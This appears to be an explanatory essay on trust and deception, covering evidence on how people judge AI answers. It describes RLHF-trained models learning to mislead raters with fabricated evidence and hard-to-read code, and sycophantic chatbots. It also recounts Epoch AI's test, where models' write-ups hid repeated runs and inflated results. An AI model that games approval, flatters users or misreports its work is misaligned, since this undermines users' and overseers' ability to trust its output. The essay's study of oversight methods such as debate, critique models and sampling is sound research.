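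In *Inherited Trust and Growth*, Algan and Cahuc (2010) estimated how trusting each country used to be from the attitudes of Americans whose ancestors had left it at different times. This avoids the problem of reverse causation, because today's growth in Sweden can't have made a Swedish emigrant's great-grandchildren in Minnesota more trusting. Changes in inherited trust were still associated with changes in income. The method assumes that families pass on attitudes fairly faithfully for generations and that emigrants were typical of the people they left behind.

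Even if trust causes growth, these results are weak evidence about distrust of media. The survey question is about people, and someone can believe that most people are honest while doubting every video from an unknown account. The answers may also reflect how honest a country's people actually are. Knack and Keefer cite an experiment in which researchers dropped wallets in European cities, and people returned more of them in countries with higher trust (a correlation of 0.67). Voice cloning can affect only people's trust, not their honesty, so it changes only part of what the survey measures.

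Differences in trust between countries built up over generations, along with laws and institutions, and nobody knows whether a sudden fall in trust would have the same effect in reverse. Knack and Keefer's estimate implies that the fall in American trust from 46% to 34% should have cut annual growth by about one percentage point. American growth did slow, but so did growth in Denmark, where trust rose.

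Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016), in *The Right Amount of Trust*, found that people with fairly high trust earned the most. Less trusting people missed opportunities, while more trusting people were easier to cheat. As in the decision model, if AI made fraud much more common, some loss of trust would be the right response.

### What happened to email and phone calls

Email made deception cheap before AI did. By 2010 well over 80% of all email was spam, a far higher share than most estimates give for AI fakes in any channel today. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earned spammers worldwide about $200 million. Yet people kept using email, and most now see little spam.

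Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that a sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would make bulk sending hard again. Hardly anyone adopted the idea for email. Instead, providers filtered messages automatically, based on the wording, reports from other users and the sender's record. In the decision model, this cut the effort of checking almost to zero. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from. But people who run small mail servers often find that large providers reject their honest messages.

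AI weakens spam filters that look for the same wording in millions of messages, because it can write each one differently. But it doesn't help a spammer with no sending history look like an established sender. Filters are much better at stopping bulk mail than at stopping a single careful message to one company's accounts department, and such targeted messages are likely to cause the largest losses.

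Phone calls had a worse outcome. Automatic dialling made unwanted calls almost free, and phone companies were slow to block them. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered calls from unknown numbers. That year, many calls from health workers to people who had been near someone with COVID-19 went unanswered. Generalised distrust did real harm here without any AI. Most people adapted by answering only known contacts and letting others leave a message, so the harm fell mainly on strangers with something important to say.

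Buyers and sellers have used reputation to solve the same problem. In an experiment on eBay that Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an established seller of vintage postcards sold matched sets under his own name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record. Where reputation isn't enough, people deal repeatedly with the same partners. The sociologist Peter Kollock described markets in Thailand where buyers could judge rice on the spot and bought it from anyone, but could not judge raw rubber until months later. Rubber buyers stayed with growers they knew, often for generations.

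Solutions like these restore trust between people with a history but leave newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick explained why in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If cheats can freely return under new names, as the reporters whom Stenberg banned could, everyone has to treat each new name as a possible cheat, and honest newcomers must put up with poor treatment until they have built a record. An entry fee would discourage cheats from coming back, but it would also keep out people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggested that a trusted intermediary could give each person a single, irreplaceable identifier unconnected to their real name, which would prevent cheats from starting again without making anyone pay to enter.

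## Studies of people judging the output of AI systems

An identifier can show who sent a message, but a chatbot's user already knows where an answer came from and still has to decide whether it is right. Usually nobody is trying to deceive them, but a wrong answer tends to read as smoothly as a right one.

People's judgements of AI answers matter at several stages. During training, paid raters say which answers are better, and the model learns to produce more like them. People also compare finished models, for example on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Finally, each user decides whether to act on the answers they get. Mistakes by raters can do the most harm, because they affect how the model answers everyone.

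### Why people accept AI answers

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI. His examples include students who used references that an AI system had made up. An invented reference has an author, a title and a year like any other, so nothing prompts the reader to doubt that it exists. Levine calls fact-checking the gold standard for judging accuracy, but under his theory people check only once something has made them suspicious. The example is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, since some of the students may have had doubts and not bothered to check.

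Sperber and Mercier think people are always slightly on guard, so they need a different explanation. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests one. People who talk fluently about a technical subject usually know it, and people who work hard to help someone usually mean well. A language model writes fluently and helpfully about everything with almost no effort. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent and helpful, but this isn't evidence of knowledge or goodwill as it would be in a person. People have learned to discount advertisements because the seller obviously wants their money. A chatbot has no obvious motive, although the company that runs it may have one.

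Psychologists have tested part of this. They have often found that people rate statements as truer when the statements are easier to take in. The claim that chatbots slip past people's vigilance is a hypothesis, and Maynard presents it as one. He also speculates that sophisticated thinkers may be more vulnerable than others. The nearest evidence points the other way, since people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting an AI's arguments in experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

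The best evidence on over-trust comes from experiments in which psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. For some students it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong answer on all four. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much students had come to rely on the assistant. They had warned students that it might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

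In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had been unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed with the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Of these, 95% switched to the assistant's answer if it had always been right, and 61% switched even if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. (Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure.)

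In a third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant had the harder task of talking each student out of the correct answer they had been most confident about. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who had feedback | Students who had none |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not distinguish a reliable assistant from a useless one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Feedback protected them from the useless assistant, but two-thirds of them accepted an error from the reliable one after it had been right four times. It is sensible to trust an adviser with a good record, but that record doesn't protect people from the adviser's rare mistakes.

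Students' trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors, as truth-default theory predicts. But they paid some attention to content. Their first conversation was about a question they felt sure of. In it, the assistant persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage for the truth disappeared on questions they were unsure about, which are the questions people are most likely to take to a chatbot.

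These results probably overstate how much people over-trust chatbots in everyday use. The students had little at stake, and ordinary chatbots aren't always wrong or instructed to defend wrong answers. But ordinary users often get no feedback, or get it months later.

### How training on approval can reward convincing errors

Developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models more helpful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) outlines the standard version, which works like this:

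1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model usually relies on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

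P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A is wrong but fluent, answer B is right but hesitant, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. The scores that best fit their choices put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training the model to earn higher scores then unintentionally pushes it towards fluent errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in rating data, and recommends fact-checking and expert raters.

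A second calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong answers they approve. Then:

approval = pH + (1 − p)F

If a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 60% of its answers overall. If its wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To reach that level without making its wrong answers more convincing, the model would have to get 81% of its answers right. On hard questions, a model may learn to convince raters much more easily than it learns to answer correctly.

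In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make a model deceptive. Some models read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for their choice. The researchers trained these models with scores based on human ratings. Another model wrote short programs, and they trained it on whether each program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human ratings.

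People then judged output from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups approved more of the output from after the training, but it was hardly more correct.

| Task and source of the training scores | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Raters' verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
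|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41%, then 65% | 43%, then 59% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 47%, then 70% | 41%, then 48% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 30%, then 48% | 31%, then 46% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance, though they hadn't put in less effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were also harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a rater wrote.

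Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The experiment is dated in some respects. Its models were tiny by current standards, and a model that is usually right produces fewer errors that could convince people. The raters also had little time. But people now give AI much harder work, and an expert with an hour to check a week's worth of it may be no more able to catch errors than a reader with three minutes to check a long passage.

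### Unsteady raters, flattery and inflated results

More recent research suggests that raters often don't have firm views. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases they didn't object, and many explained why the rejected answer was better.

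This suggests that many raters could easily have chosen the other answer, but it isn't an error rate, because real rating projects don't swap people's choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Developers may not notice such errors. Wu reversed some of the choices in a set of ratings and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 points. Reversing half left no information in the ratings, so picking the answer the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random. The top score still rose as Wu chose from more answers, so anyone watching only the scores would have thought the results were steadily improving.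 Errors in close comparisons did far more damage than errors in easy ones, and raters are least consistent on close comparisons.

Raters who like being told they are right may also teach models to flatter. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to supply evidence for the user's guess. Other participants saw random examples of the true rule, some of which didn't fit their guesses and so gave them reason to reconsider. Like the one-sided arguments that worry McKenna, this kind of flattery is hard to detect because every example the chatbot offers can be true. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was also the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion.

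Models can also overstate their own work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, tried to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and that Fable's method didn't help.

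The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made old ideas look new. Owen and Bye can't say whether the models were cheating or confused, and one task is a small sample. The test also doesn't show that training on human approval caused the problem, since rewarding high scores could have the same effect.

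Very little in the write-ups was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence might have found nothing wrong. The researchers had to go through the experiments themselves, and this checking can cancel much of the benefit of having AI do the work.

People who know a job well can still judge AI's attempts at it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so the staff noticed weaknesses that the index did not show.

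### Rejecting correct answers

People can also trust AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. The researchers made up an AI lie detector so that they could control its accuracy, and showed its verdict beside each account. For half the participants, the detector was right 89% of the time.

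The researchers scored performance as the chance of rating a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90 on its own. People who could see its verdicts scored 0.76, so they would have scored higher if they had copied it.

Participants disagreed with the detector most when it classified a statement as a lie, and their disagreement grew with the confidence of the verdict. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because a verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room to disagree. But confident verdicts of "true" did not produce the same effect. Truth bias is a likely reason, along with reluctance to call someone a liar based on a machine's verdict. That reluctance would often be wise outside the experiment, since real lie-detection programs vary a lot in accuracy and work poorly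 on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

People can also be too distrustful outside lie detection. Erlei and colleagues found that participants made too little use of accurate AI systems. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed good suggestions, though others may have asked poor questions.

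It is less clear whether people distrust AI in general. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in a commenter was 3.69 when a label said the commenter was human, 2.93 when it said AI, and 2.83 when there was no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust and the AI label did not measurably lower it. Jones and colleagues found the opposite preference. Their participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

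An example shows the harm of trusting an AI system too little. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its user, working alone, would get 60% of any set of these questions right.

| What the user does | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answers everything alone | 60 |
| Overrules 30 of the AI's answers at random | 81 |
| Overrules 30, including all 10 errors | 88 |
| Accepts everything | 90 |
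| Overrules only the 10 errors | 96 |

The user in the third row spots every error and still does worse than someone who accepts every answer, because they also replace 20 correct answers with less reliable ones of their own. Overruling the AI helps only when the user is good at spotting its errors or is more accurate than the AI. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, this user would do better to ignore it.

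Suspicion is even less useful when a rater can't tell good answers from bad. In the approval formula, the model's gain from being right is H minus F. If a rater approves 70% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, that gain is 5 points. A warning might make the rater much stricter, lowering the figures to 40% and 35%, but the gain would still be 5 points. When raters choose between two answers, strictness has no effect, because marking both down equally doesn't change which one is ahead. The gain grows only if raters get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and for that they need more time, more knowledge or a way to check.

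### What a check can certify

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people should trust AI systems that have shown competence and whose claims others could disprove if they were false. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Some kinds of AI output already come close to meeting both conditions.

A machine-checked proof comes closest. Its author writes the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Mathematicians have used this method when reading a proof wasn't enough. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and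 a large team finished a machine-checked version in 2014, which removed the remaining doubt. AI models can now write long proofs in this form.

The check shows that the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, but someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what was intended. For example, a program would accept a proof of almost anything about "whole numbers that are both even and odd", because no such numbers exist. Still, a person can check a one-page statement far more easily than a thousand-page argument.

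Software tests show only that a program gave the right output for the inputs somebody tried. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass five random tests about 95% of the time, and 300 random tests about 5% of the time. These figures are too optimistic if training has rewarded the model for passing the kind of test a rater would write, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code as well. That saves time, but a model that has misunderstood a task may build the same misunderstanding into its tests, so a person who knows what the program is for should write at least some of them.

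Readers can also check whether a cited source exists. This takes a minute or two, and would have exposed the references Levine's students used. In 2023 lawyers in New York submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. Opposing lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

A reader who opens a source learns that it exists and what it says, but not whether it is right or whether many other sources disagree with it. In the 2024 experiment, some of the trained models quoted real fragments of a passage to support a wrong answer, and even raters who compared the quotation with the passage had trouble judging these answers.

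Automatic checks can also replace raters in training. If a model is rewarded only when a proof checker accepts its proof, sounding convincing doesn't increase its reward. But developers have to choose the check carefully, because the models in Epoch's test inflated the measurement they were given as a goal.

### When no check exists

Much of what people ask AI for is hard to check. Career advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then nobody can say how the alternative would have turned out. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tests of whether AI can do research are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results, which leaves out a lot of what researchers do.

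One substitute is to find judges who already know the subject unusually well. In the two case studies the article describes, AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. These authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were far better placed to notice problems than an ordinary reviewer, but few AI results will ever have such a judge.

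Checking a random sample thoroughly is more practical than checking every output thoroughly. Suppose an AI system produces 100 analyses and 20 contain serious errors. An expert who examines ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and the organisation then knows not to rely on the rest. This protects people much better than a quick look at all 100, as long as the expert can recognise an error given enough time. It works badly when errors are rare but disastrous. If only one of the 100 analyses were bad, the expert would miss it nine times out of ten.

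A model's good record on questions with known answers is also evidence that it can be trusted, but the record may not carry over to questions without known answers. Training may have rewarded the model for being correct on the first kind of question and for being persuasive on the second. A user who trusted it on politics because it had been right about arithmetic would then trust it too much.

### Whether AI can help people judge

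AI can also help people find errors in other AI output. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 another OpenAI team, led by Nat McAleese, trained a model to look for bugs in code. It caught many that people had missed, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they reported fewer false ones than it did alone.

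In a related method called debate, two sides argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that pointing out a flaw in an argument is easier than hiding one. In an early test in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions, along with replies to the opposing side, but these did not make the judges more accurate.

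Later experiments had better results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

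These successes depended partly on the set-up. One side was always right, and the debaters knew the story while the judges didn't, so even a short quotation gave a judge useful information. Khan and colleagues also marked which quotations appeared in the story, so judges didn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately. It is less clear that debate would help when both sides are wrong, or when the dispute depends on an argument the judge can't follow.

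AI fact-checkers have had mixed results too. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model identified most false headlines correctly, but showing people its verdicts did not make them better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and an automated correction, and found that people's existing beliefs limited the correction's effect. Researchers at Penn State found that people tend to trust AI fact-checkers about as much as human ones, so lack of trust in machines may not be the main obstacle.

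Developers can also replace human raters with AI, which is much cheaper. Wu tested 15 models as judges by pressuring them to abandon a choice they had just made. Across the 13 models with clean results, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. Most of the 15 detected the error when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, which the human raters had rarely done, so neither kind of judge was better in every way.

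Asking an AI judge for its reasons is not a reliable safeguard. *R-Align* (2026) tested two AI judges on three sets of comparisons and found that they gave unsound reasons for between 20% and 62% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set. A judge that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons may fail when the questions change, and a model trained to score well with it can learn to exploit those reasons, much as Wen's models learned to exploit the habits of human raters.
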